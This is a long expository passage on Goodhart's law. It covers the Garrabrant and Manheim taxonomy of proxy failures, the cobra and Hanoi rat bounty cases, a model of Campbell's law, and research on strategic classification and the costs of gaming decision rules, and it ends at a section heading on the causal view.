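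Even making a test more accurate can backfire. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 for pupils whose goal is between −1 and 1, and is zero for everyone else, so the test is exact for outstanding pupils and noisy for average ones. Outstanding pupils get a very high mark only if they deserve it, which is extremely rare. Average pupils can get one by luck, so they fill the top of the list. Kwa and colleagues say the average goal of the selected pupils goes to 0 as the cutoff rises. It should go to 1, because pupils at the upper edge of the noisy group need the least luck. At high cutoffs, this is still worse than using a test that is equally noisy for everyone, which would make the average goal rise without limit.

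Dependence between the error and the goal can also produce the harm Wentworth asked for. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is close to zero. Among cases with a proxy above 10, the average goal is about 1/100 in one version and 1/1,000 in another. Surprisingly, the version with the lighter tail has the lower average, because a large error there is stronger evidence of a tiny goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so an ordinary check of the proxy's accuracy might not reveal a problem. But the error's tail is thickest where the goal is lowest, and harder selection drives the average goal down without limit.

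Garrabrant's ranking therefore holds when the error is independent of the goal, since regressional failure then at worst wastes the effort of selecting, while extremal failure can leave the decision-maker worse off. In the earlier example, where G = 20 − M for high marks, a school with M = 25 has a G of −5. When the error depends on the goal, the two failures are hard to tell apart, because in both the relation between M and G looks fine in ordinary cases and breaks down at high values of M. Thomas and Kwa, who set out to study regressional failure, think extremal failure is more important overall.

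Wentworth explains the harm through trade-offs, using the example of a Soviet nail factory. The value of the factory's output depends on the number of nails, their size and their strength. The number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to buy, because in his simplified factory extra machines affect only the number. But it is a bad proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but also smaller ones.

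If the factory started with a random mould, a smaller one would be as likely to help as to hurt. But most organisations have already made the improvements that nobody objects to, so improving one thing now makes another worse. Economists call this position a Pareto optimum. From there, making more nails means making them smaller or weaker. That may still be worthwhile for a while if the nails were larger or stronger than they needed to be, but past some point the losses outweigh the gains.

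A reader of Wentworth's post simplified this to an example with two numbers. Suppose a factory wants x + y to be as large as possible, but x² + y² cannot exceed 2. The best choice is x = 1 and y = 1, which gives a total of 2. If the factory can measure only x and pushes it as high as it will go, x reaches 1.41 and y falls to 0, so the total is 1.41. Wentworth pointed out that x looks like a good proxy because raising it does raise the total away from the limit. This is an extremal failure, and whether it leaves the factory worse off depends on where the factory began. A badly run factory that started with both numbers at zero gains 1.41 by maximising x, while one that was already at the best point loses 0.59.

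## The taxonomy, second half: failures caused by intervention and by other agents

So far the education authority has only chosen among schools as it found them. If it tries to raise marks itself, it also risks causal failure. Garrabrant's original definition of this failure differs from the one in the 2018 paper.

For Garrabrant, causal failure occurs when someone notices that a proxy and a goal are correlated and raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players tend to be tall, and take up basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant instead use the term for cases where the decision-maker's own action destroys the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, which can happen even when the goal rises.

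### A success that counts as a failure

In the earlier drawing, a calm home, X, raises both learning and marks, which have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the authority opens quiet study rooms that raise X from an average of 0 to 2 for every child. Average learning and average marks both rise to 1.55. But X no longer varies between children, so the remaining differences in learning and in marks are unrelated noise, and the correlation drops to 0. For Garrabrant this is simply a good policy, but under the 2018 definition it is a causal failure, because marks no longer help identify the children who have learned most.

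Causal failure, in Garrabrant's sense, can also occur without changing the correlation. Suppose the authority coaches every child in exam technique and this adds exactly one point to every mark. Marks rise but learning doesn't. The correlation is still 0.6 and every child keeps the same rank, so it is hard to say that the relationship has collapsed.

Garrabrant's remedy was to check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, describes a planner who could pass this check and still fail. The planner kills birds that eat the crops in order to protect the harvest, but the birds were also eating other pests, which now multiply. Manheim counts this as causal failure because the action changed how birds and harvests were linked. He thinks merely having the wrong causal graph leads only to regressional or extremal failure.

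The contrast is shaky because the birds had been eating pests all along, so the planner's graph was wrong from the start. Manheim also calls causal failure "always a mistake of understanding" in this post, although he and Garrabrant wrote in their paper that it requires no mistake. The paper's example is more convincing. Someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but the windmills slow the wind, so the old measurements stop applying even if the builder foresaw this.

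Manheim also doubts that decision-makers can reliably carry out Garrabrant's check. He argues that even randomised trials can mislead unless researchers test every combination of causes. With only ten yes-or-no factors, there are 1,024 combinations to test.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three graphs of causal failure, which differ in the variable the decision-maker acts on.

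In a *shared cause* intervention, the decision-maker sets a variable that influences both the proxy and the goal, as the study rooms did. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated results. The teacher trains the pupils in general test-taking skills. Pupils then differ less in these skills, so their results on one test become a worse guide to their results on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the overall outcome need not be worse, although pushing further in the same direction may achieve little.

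An *intermediary* intervention acts on a step between the goal and the proxy. Suppose children who have learned more write better coursework, and better coursework earns higher marks. If the authority gives every child a model essay to copy, marks go up without any change in learning, and neither the coursework nor the marks depend any longer on what each child has learned.

The third graph shows *metric manipulation*, in which the decision-maker sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher rewrites the marks. If the teacher changes only some of them, the marks as a whole become less useful but not worthless.

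Under Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal if it disappears when the decision-maker only selects cases with a high proxy value instead of producing them. The table applies this test to the three graphs, assuming an initial correlation of 0.6 and an intervention that brings the average mark to 1.55.

| Intervention | Correlation of G and M afterwards | Average G afterwards | Average G among children selected for a mark of 1.55 |
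|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause (study rooms) | 0 | 1.55 | 0.93 |
| Intermediary (model essay) | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Metric manipulation (every mark set to 1.55) | None, since all marks are equal | 0 | 0.93 |

Selection doesn't increase anyone's learning, so the last column shows only how much learning a mark of 1.55 used to indicate. With the model essay or the rewritten marks, the same mark indicates no extra learning. With the study rooms, it indicates more learning than before, so this case is not a failure by Garrabrant's test.

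A decision-maker who only selects can therefore avoid causing this failure, but cannot stop other people from intervening. School heads who know the authority will reward the schools with the highest averages may start raising their averages in the easiest way available.

### When somebody else acts

Manheim and Garrabrant note that when a teacher rewrites marks, the failure is causal only if the teacher is the decision-maker. If the authority is the decision-maker and the teacher is an agent with other aims, the failure is adversarial.

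The taxonomy divides adversarial failure according to whether the decision-maker has offered the agent an incentive. *Adversarial misalignment* does not require one. The agent has its own goal, knows how the decision-maker will select, and acts beforehand to turn that selection to its advantage. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of electricity markets that use known criteria to set producers' output and prices. A power plant's owner can plan its maintenance so that the calculation produces prices in the owner's favour. Manheim says that Enron, the American energy company, did this legally.

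In a *cobra effect*, the decision-maker uses an incentive to make the agent care about the proxy, M, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus M. The decision-maker hopes the agent will increase M by advancing G, but the agent finds another way to increase M.

These two are hard to tell apart. A reader of *new paper expanding on the goodhart taxonomy*, the online post that announced the paper, suggested an example of adversarial misalignment. A grant-maker who wants practical applications gives priority to proposals that promise them, so researchers promise applications and carry on with theory. The grant-maker is only selecting among proposals, but a researcher who writes a misleading one to get the money is also responding to an incentive.

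### Cobras and rats

The cobra effect is named after a story about colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "supposed" event. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an investigation by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society, concludes that the rewards were real but the breeding almost certainly never happened.

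The government of Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. It paid for 74 snakes that March and 425,057 in March 1873. It then halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. That September a newspaper repeated an allegation that people were breeding snakes, but the writer doubted it, because so many snakes lived on wild land that nobody needed to breed them. In 1887 naturalists told the government of Bombay that breeding was "highly improbable". They suspected that the rumour arose because people who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn a reward.

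The Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. That doesn't prove nobody bred cobras, but a rumour that people already doubted at the time isn't enough to support the story.

Hanoi provides a better case, which the historian Michael Vann describes in Franceschini's interview *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In April 1902, fearing plague, the French authorities offered a few cents for each rat's tail brought to a police station. The daily count rose from a few hundred to many thousands, and passed 20,000 on one day. After about three months, officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

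The authorities wanted fewer rats in the city (G) and counted tails (M). Rat farms and smuggling were new causes of tails that had presumably not mattered before anyone paid for tails. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *normal* cobra effect, in which the agent finds and changes a cause of the proxy that the decision-maker had not considered or had assumed was constant. Cutting off a tail and releasing the rat is closer to manipulating the metric directly, since the tail counted as a dead rat even though the rat was still alive.

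In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent responds to the incentive only by selecting. Manheim and Garrabrant give no concrete example, but a rumour Campbell reported, about teaching contractors who accepted only the children with the lowest initial scores, fits well if the contractors' fee depends on how much scores rise. Such a contractor changes neither the children nor the test, and only makes an ordinary regressional failure worse.

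### A model called "Campbell's law"

Manheim and Garrabrant connect Campbell's law with adversarial misalignment and call a small model of it "Campbell's Law". In the model, the decision-maker's metric is the decision-maker's goal plus an irrelevant variable, X, and the agent's metric is the agent's goal multiplied by X.

Suppose the authority appoints head teachers by interview, and the interview score is the candidate's quality plus charm (X), which doesn't help a school. A deputy draws up the shortlist and wants allies to get the jobs. The deputy's goal is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, and X is +1 for a charming candidate and −1 for a charmless one. The four combinations are equally common and, to begin with, all candidates are equally good.

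| Candidate | Deputy's goal | X | Deputy's metric (goal × X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming ally | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Charmless ally | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Charming rival | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Charmless rival | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Across all four rows, the deputy's metric and goal agree twice and disagree twice, so they are uncorrelated. A deputy who shortlists by this metric puts forward charming allies and charmless rivals. Half the people on the list are rivals, so anyone checking it for favouritism would see nothing odd. But the authority then picks the shortlisted candidates with the highest interview scores. These are the charming ones, and they are all allies, because the deputy's metric and goal are identical among candidates with X = +1.

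Manheim calls the agent's choice of metric "purely parasitic". Multiplying by charm helps the agent find allies only because the authority is about to select for charm.

Manheim and Garrabrant say the correlation is zero for a normally distributed X with any average, but this is true only if the average is zero. When X is independent of the agent's goal, the covariance between the goal and its product with X equals the average of X times the variance of the goal. If three quarters of the candidates were charming, X would average 0.5 and the correlation would be 0.5. The deputy would still get only allies appointed, but somebody might notice that three quarters of the shortlist were allies.

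When the candidates are equally good, the authority loses nothing by its own standards. Now suppose that the allies are all poor heads, with a quality of −1, and the rivals are all good ones, with a quality of +1. Without the deputy's shortlist, the authority would choose a charming rival, who scores 2. The shortlist contains only charming poor heads, who score −1 + 1 = 0, and charmless good heads, who score 1 − 1 = 0, so the authority can't use the interview to tell them apart.

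This is a good model of indicator corruption, but it leaves out the other half of Campbell's law, which is the harm to the activity being measured. The deputy's filtering doesn't change how well the candidates can run schools. In the police stations that Skolnick studied, by contrast, the effort to raise clearance rates changed how suspects were punished.

Manheim and Garrabrant remark that agents could alter the causal structure instead of selecting, and that it is unclear whether this difference matters to the dynamics. For Campbell it matters a great deal, since filtering a list leaves the activity alone and changing how people teach or police does not. Most of his cases also involve fees, jobs or promotion, which would make them cobra effects in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. (The name has other uses as well. Ashton, in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, applies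 it to the mistake of acting on something that correlates with a goal but does not reliably cause it, which requires no second agent.)

### Is "adversarial" a fourth kind?

The online post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raises several objections to the four categories. One is that regressional failure isn't what Goodhart's law was about, because an imperfect measure that works as well at the top as elsewhere hasn't stopped being a good measure. Another is that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. A third is that the adversarial category is defined by who acts, while the others have statistical definitions, which makes it hard to show that the four cover every case without overlapping. The author later dropped this third objection after concluding that no single formalism would fit everything.

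The complaint was a good one, and Manheim largely conceded it in his reply. He wrote that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view there are three mechanisms, and any of them can occur with or without another agent.

| Mechanism | The authority acts alone | Another agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It picks the school with the highest average, which was partly lucky | A contractor with a fee for gains accepts only the lowest scorers |
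| Extremal | It picks the schools that set the most homework, far beyond the useful amount | An adviser who earns more for each hour of homework recommends only those schools |
| Causal | It adds points to every mark | A teacher secretly corrects answer sheets |

The post's author tried to divide the adversarial category further by asking how a person who delegates work can set the wrong incentive. The outcome that the incentive rewards most may differ from the one the person wants. Or the two may match, but the incentive may discourage some of the steps toward that outcome. For example, suppose people who earn up to $50,000 pay 10% of their income in tax, and people who earn more pay 15% of their entire income. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000 but would keep only $43,350 after a $1,000 raise, and so has a reason to turn it down.

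Another type is corrupted information, where the agent finds it easier to deceive than to deliver results. The post's author was unsure whether to include companies such as Fannie Mae, the American mortgage firm, where bonuses for reported earnings encouraged executives to inflate the accounts and sacrifice long-term profit. In Campbell's terms, inflating the accounts corrupts the indicator, while sacrificing long-term profit corrupts the process.

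In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* (2018), Manheim had already called his summary of the category insufficient and replaced it with five forms, two of which need no adversary.

*Accidental steering* happens when several agents together push a system somewhere that none of them expected. In the earlier homework example, the best amount was 10 hours a week. If four subject teachers who all want the children to learn each set 4 hours, the children get 16, and the value falls from a possible 5 to 3.2. Manheim's real example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

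*Coordination failure* happens when agents with compatible goals waste effort competing, as when scientists spend time on grant applications instead of research. The remaining forms involve an opponent, and still include *adversarial misalignment*. In *input spoofing and filtering*, the opponent feeds the decision-maker false or selected evidence, for example by inventing reviews or discouraging unhappy customers from leaving real ones. In *goal co-option*, the opponent tampers with the decision-maker's own goal or with the system it runs on.

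Manheim hoped that the five forms were complete and did not overlap, but he wasn't sure of either. He had reason for doubt, because he placed his own "Campbell's law" example under goal co-option in this September 2018 post and under adversarial optimisation in *Multiparty Dynamics* the following month.

### Typologies based on other distinctions

Other writers have tried to classify the failures without asking who acts. Neth distinguishes proxies by how they relate to the goal in *Against Proxy Optimization*. A proxy may cover only some of what matters, as when an authority tests arithmetic but not history. It may cover everything that matters but give it the wrong weights. Or it may measure something else that correlates with the goal, such as attendance.

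Majka and El-Mhamdi find Manheim and Garrabrant's categories helpful but think they do not fully formalise the problem. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, they and Bouaziz use causal graphs to go further. They conclude that a program that learns from data without accounting for the causal structure behind the data can end up pursuing a proxy at odds with the true goal. They distinguish three structures. In ordinary confounding, as in the calm home example, a further variable influences both the proxy and the goal. They present the second structure, "mirror confounding", as new, and adapt the third, a "cascading" structure, from earlier work. Each graph includes the features from which the program learns as well as the proxy and the goal, so the error can begin during learning, before anyone games the proxy.

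The most ambitious alternative comes from Convergence Analysis, a research group. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, starts from a graph I → G → M, in which an intervention influences the goal and the goal influences its measure. On this account, every failure comes from a mistaken belief about the graph, and the belief can concern any of three things:

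- **Structure**, meaning which variables influence which. Researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques in the brain help to cause Alzheimer's disease. If the plaques are only a symptom, drugs that remove them may not help patients.
- **Function**, meaning how strongly and in what shape one variable influences another. Doctors used to advise parents to keep small children away from allergens, which turned out to have the opposite of the intended effect.
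- **Randomness**, meaning how chance varies. People who assume that very severe accidents are rarer than they are will prepare too little for them.

Each of the three beliefs can be wrong from the start, go out of date before the decision-maker acts, or fail because of the action itself, which makes nine types of failure.

This scheme handles the planner and the birds well. Mateusz argues that, strictly speaking, acting on a variable cannot change a complete causal graph. If it seems to, the graph was incomplete, and in this case it left out the other pests. Mateusz also counts a result as a failure only if the decision-maker would have acted differently knowing that result. The study rooms would therefore be a success, as they were for Garrabrant. But if an authority understood the whole graph and opened the rooms anyway, marks would still no longer show who had learned most, a loss that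 Manheim and Garrabrant's definition covers but Mateusz's does not.

Mateusz's scheme fits the older categories poorly in places. It explains regressional failure by an extra arrow that runs directly from the intervention to the measure. That describes coaching for a test, but regressional failure needs no intervention, since it also occurs when an authority picks the top school from a list. The scheme is also very broad. Mateusz's examples of functional error include the belief that planets move in circles, which Kepler corrected, but that error didn't involve using a proxy to control anything.

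This scheme treats adversarial failure as one way the world can differ between the time of learning and the time of action. That removes the original taxonomy's awkward mixture of statistics and agents, but it puts a teacher who learns the authority's rule and changes the marks in the same category as a change in the weather. An authority can wait for better weather or collect newer data about it, but the teacher will respond to the next rule as well.

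## Strategic classification: gaming as a game the decision-maker can anticipate

Strategic classification studies how a decision-maker can plan for people's responses to a rule before publishing it. The rule accepts or rejects people based on their *features*, such as test scores or bank balances, which they can change at a cost. In strategic classification, the amount of distortion to expect depends on what a favourable decision is worth and what it costs to change a feature, whereas Campbell's law gives no way to work it out.

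The field takes its name from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which presents gaming as an instance of Goodhart's law. The paper begins with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books. Institutions often keep their rules secret to prevent this. Hardt and colleagues looked for rules that would still work when everyone knew them.

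### The game

The paper calls the game's two players Jury and Contestant. Here, Jury is an admissions authority and Contestant is an applicant with features x, who is either truly qualified or not.

1. The authority publishes a rule that accepts or rejects any set of features.
2. The applicant studies the rule and may change x to y, at a cost c(x, y). This formula is the *cost function*, and both players know it.
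3. The authority applies the rule to y.

The applicant's *best response* is the y that maximizes the value of the decision minus the cost. Someone who would get in anyway changes nothing. Anyone else makes the lowest-cost change that gets them in, unless that cost exceeds the value of a place.

The authority wants to judge as many people as possible correctly, and the correct judgment depends on their original features. The game therefore assumes that nobody becomes better qualified by responding to the rule. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) calls such responses "cosmetic" and studies a version in which a response can also change the true outcome.

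Suppose applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with 5 or more are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from a place and loses 0.5 for each point they add to their score, so they will add up to two points to get in, assuming they go ahead when they would exactly break even. If the authority sets the bar at 5, everyone who started with 3 or more gets in, including unqualified applicants who make up a fifth of the whole pool. If it sets the bar at 7, only applicants who started with 5 or more can reach it. Every decision is then correct, even though many of the scores are inflated.

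### The guarantee and its conditions

Hardt and colleagues proved that an authority can find such a bar from examples. Their main result concerns *separable* cost functions, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

This means the cost is a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones, or zero if that difference is negative. Books fit this form because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 more. The applicants' scores also fit, with each value equal to half the corresponding score.

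With a separable cost, the authority can rank all applications by c₂, roughly how hard they are to produce, and set a single cutoff without losing accuracy. For each possible cutoff, the algorithm works out which people in a set of past examples would have found it worthwhile to meet it, counts the resulting mistakes, and picks the cutoff with the fewest. With enough examples, the resulting rule will very probably be almost as accurate as the best possible rule against the same applicants. The number of examples needed grows only moderately with the accuracy required.

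The guarantee holds only if the authority knows the cost function, its examples show people's features before any gaming, and everybody responds perfectly. For cost functions in general, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, even if the authority already knows who is qualified. This means that no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

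A rule can also be almost as accurate as the best possible rule and still be inaccurate. If each point cost only 0.05 and scores still stopped at 10, reaching 10 would be worth the cost for every applicant. No bar could then separate the qualified from the unqualified. The best possible rule would be right only half the time, so an algorithm that matched it would be useless even though it satisfied the guarantee.

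Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people review places. The data contained 7,076 reviews, half of them labelled as spam. Each review had 60 features, and the experiment used the 15 most informative. They set a cost coefficient for each feature by judgement. Removing a web link or phone number got a coefficient of 1, because a spammer loses business without it. Gaining followers also got 1, while adding words or capital letters got 0.1.

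The experiment compared the paper's algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight boundary and ignores gaming. To make the comparison fairer, the paper's algorithm was given a somewhat inaccurate cost function. It still did better once spammers could game even a little, and combining the two methods often did better still. The reviews were real, but the gaming was simulated, with spammers assumed to respond perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can tolerate errors about costs, but provides little evidence of how real spammers would react.

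### Who pays for a higher bar

The bar at 7 is perfect for the authority, but a qualified applicant with a score of 6 must now spend 0.5 to get a place that would have been free if scores were honest. A qualified applicant with a score of 5 must spend 1, the full value of the place.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this with the *social burden*, the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to be sure of acceptance. The table gives the social burden for the example.

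| Bar | Who gets in | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 and up | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | 4 and up | 10% | 0.05 |
| 7 | 5 and up | 0% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 6 and up | 10% | 0.45 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever becoming a more promising candidate takes some effort or money and becoming a less promising one takes none. As the bar rises, accuracy improves up to some point and then declines, while the social burden never falls. Any gain in accuracy over the ordinary bar, here 5, therefore increases the burden on qualified people. Bars above 7 are worse for both sides, but between 5 and 7 the authority must choose between greater accuracy and a lighter burden. After a disaster, for example, an aid organisation might accept some false claims so that people don't have to go to great expense to prove their need.

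In this example, raising the bar from 5 to 6 or 7 changes who games but not the total amount of gaming. In each case, a fifth of the applicants game their scores upward by an average of one point. With the bar at 5, these are unqualified people gaming to get in, and at 7 they are qualified people gaming to stay in.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) lets a decision-maker give up some accuracy for better social outcomes when training the decision rule.

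### When one group pays more

Suppose each point costs a second group of applicants 1, perhaps because they cannot afford a tutor, so they will raise their scores by at most one point. If the bar stays at 7, qualified members of this group whose original scores are from 5 to just under 6 will be rejected. If the authority lowers the bar to 6, it will admit exactly the qualified members of the second group, but it will also admit unqualified members of the first.

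| Bar | First group gets in from | Second group gets in from | Who is misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5 | Unqualified members of the first group, from 4 to 5 |
| 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Some of each |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | Qualified members of the second group, from 5 to 6 |

A bar below 6 would only add wrongful admissions, and one above 7 would only add wrongful rejections. Any sensible bar therefore lies between 6 and 7, where every mistake either wrongly admits someone from the low-cost group or wrongly rejects someone from the high-cost group. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved this for a wide range of cost functions, assuming the authority must use the same rule for both groups. They point out that the guarantee of Hardt and colleagues does not hold here, even when the authority knows both groups' costs.

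If the groups are equally large, every bar from 6 to 7 produces the same number of mistakes, so the authority has no reason to prefer one for accuracy. The choice still matters a great deal to the applicants.

Milli and colleagues compared the two groups' social burdens. If qualified members of both groups have the same scores but the second group's costs are κ times as high, the difference in burden is κ − 1 times the first group's burden, so it grows as the bar rises. In the example, κ is 2, and the difference is 0.05 with the bar at 6 and 0.20 with the bar at 7. The difference can also grow when costs are equal, if one group's qualified members tend to have lower scores.

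Milli and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the score required for a loan therefore widened the difference in burden between the two groups, at every cost per point the researchers tried. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers had no data on what it costs anyone to raise a credit score, so the size of the difference is unknown.

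Hu and colleagues showed that subsidising the group with high costs, an obvious remedy, can harm everyone except the authority. In the applicant example, suppose the authority starts with a bar at 6, then pays half of the second group's costs. Both groups now pay 0.5 per point, so the authority can raise the bar to 7 and make no mistakes. A member of the second group with a score of 5.5 used to pay 0.5 to reach 6 and now pays 0.75 to reach 7, even with the subsidy. One with a score of 6 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5. Nobody in the second group is better off. In the first group, some people lose places they were not qualified for and others pay more to get in.

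The higher standard causes the harm, not the subsidy. Hu and colleagues note that an authority can avoid this harm by offering the subsidy without raising the standard.

### Goodhart's own version

Almost fifty years after his remark in Sydney, Goodhart helped supply the theory it had lacked. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) treat the law as a problem of costly manipulation. A statistician fits a prediction model to honest past data and publishes it. People then alter their inputs to get a higher prediction, until further changes are no longer worth making.

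In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the output is a number instead of a yes or no, so everyone has a reason to manipulate their data, not only people near a cutoff. Suppose a lender predicts an applicant's score as 2 + 0.5x, where x is some measure of wealth. Each point of the predicted score is worth 1 to the applicant, and raising x by an amount a costs a²/8. The applicant raises x by 2, because any further increase would cost more than the 0.5 per unit it adds to the prediction. Every prediction is now 1 too high. They call this error *Goodhart bias*.

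Their procedure for removing it has three steps:

1. Take a candidate set of coefficients for the model.
2. Alter the honest data to show what each person would have reported if they had faced those coefficients.
3. Repeat for other candidates, and choose the coefficients that best predict the true outcomes from the altered data.

In the lender's case, the procedure leaves the slope alone and lowers the constant from 2 to 1, which cancels the bias exactly. Changing the constant is enough because everyone raises x by the same amount. If the cost depends on how large the change is relative to the true value, people with a larger x exaggerate more, and the procedure lowers the slope instead. Suppose the honest slope is 0.75 and raising x by a costs a²/(2x). If the lender publishes a slope of 0.5, people report 1.5 times their true x. Since 0.5 × 1.5x = 0.75x, the predictions are correct again.

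The correction doesn't stop the manipulation. In the first example, every applicant still spends 0.5 on raising x and gets the same prediction as if nobody had manipulated x. An applicant who stopped would save 0.5 but lose a full point, so everyone continues. Hennessy and Goodhart describe the result as wasteful manipulation that achieves nothing. Statisticians who care only about accuracy will also choose larger coefficients than someone who counted what applicants spend, and larger coefficients encourage more manipulation. Milli and colleagues found something similar for yes-or-no decisions.

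Hennessy and Goodhart assume that everyone faces the same costs of gaming and that the statistician knows them. They mention work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik in which people's costs differ and the statistician cannot remove the bias completely. Hennessy and Goodhart's model is also narrower than Goodhart's original remark, because the companies that inflated M3 were not trying to raise anyone's prediction.

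### Do people respond perfectly?

All of these results assume that people know the rule and respond to it in the best possible way. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this is a poor basis for the theory. (Hardt is also an author of the original paper.)

If applicants responded perfectly to the bar at 7, everyone who began between 5 and 7 would move to exactly 7, leaving a spike there and nobody just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in earlier studies. American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff for their best loans, but scores from 2003 show no jump there. The review site Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post a few fake reviews, but the ratings show no significant jump at the rounding points either. The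 credit evidence is weaker because lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information too. Assuming that some people find it harder than others to raise their scores would not explain the missing spikes, since everyone who moved would still stop at the cutoff.

Until grading reforms around 2012, the distribution of marks in New York's high school exit exams had a jump at the pass mark because teachers were raising marks to just above it. Teachers knew the rule exactly and could set the mark directly, as the theory assumes. Pupils knew the rule less exactly and had less precise control over their marks, which showed no jump after the reforms.

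People respond imperfectly even when they can see the whole rule. In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues rewarded people if an app guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 Americans how much each part of a college application counted, such as the CV and cover letter, and asked them to divide ten hours between the parts. A best answer was found by 21 of 27 people when there were two equally important parts, 5 of 24 when there were two unequal parts, and 1 of 24 when there were four unequal parts. This was a short exercise with no college place at stake, and people might take more care with a real application.

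Raising the bar can be a mistake when people don't respond as the theory predicts. Suppose some applicants in the original example never game. A bar at 7 wrongly shuts out the honest ones who score between 5 and 7, while a bar at 5 wrongly lets in the gamers who score between 3 and 5. These errors are equally common if half of the applicants game. If fewer than half do, the authority does best with its ordinary bar of 5, and raising it to 7 reduces accuracy and burdens qualified people. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this *over-defence*. They also describe *under-defence*, where people game more than the theory predicts. For example, an anxious applicant with a score of 4 might spend 1.5 to reach the bar at 7, though the place is worth only 1.

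Jagadeesan and colleagues found a further problem for an authority that updates its rule using new data. With the bar at 7, the only people left between 5 and 7 are honest and qualified, so the authority lowers the bar to 5, and people start gaming it again. They proved that, in a model with one feature, the bar never settles if any randomly chosen fraction of people do not game.

Their alternative is *noisy response*. Each person responds as well as possible to a slightly wrong version of the rule, so with the bar at 7 one applicant aims for 6.6 and another for 7.3. This removes the spike and the gap, and it lets the authority find a bar that is stable under small changes. The best bar is also lower. Among all models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the bar never makes anyone lose a place, perfect response leads to the highest best bar and the highest social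 burden. This result does not cover under-defence, which involves people who overspend.

Random errors may not be the right correction, though, because participants in the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly erred in the same direction, spending too little time on the most important part and too much on the least important. Ebrahimi and colleagues also showed that such mistakes can hurt the decision-maker. If qualified people tend to fall short of the bar while unqualified people overshoot it, the decision-maker would be better off with applicants who gamed perfectly. Lv and colleagues model systematic errors with prospect theory, in which people fear losses more than they value equal gains and exaggerate small chances. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) lists other work that models people who improve their response step by step or plan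 for future decisions.

Researchers still usually assume that people respond perfectly to a decision rule, according to *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026). The perfect response is hard to calculate for all but the simplest rules, which is why, according to *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), most research has considered only linear ones. Applicants facing a complicated rule presumably find the calculation hard too.

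People can learn to game a system, however. Milli and colleagues also doubt that anyone responds perfectly, but they mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that an institution could start with the ordinary bar and raise it gradually as people get better at gaming it.

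## The causal view: telling gaming from improvement

An applicant who raises a test score by studying may also become a better student. The basic game of strategic classification leaves out this possibility. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) include it in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* and ask how a decision rule affects the true outcome.

Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this contribute more. The company gets better engineers if contributing builds skill, but if skill merely makes people more likely to contribute, the extra contributions lengthen applicants' CVs without making them more skilled.

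### A definition based on what would have happened

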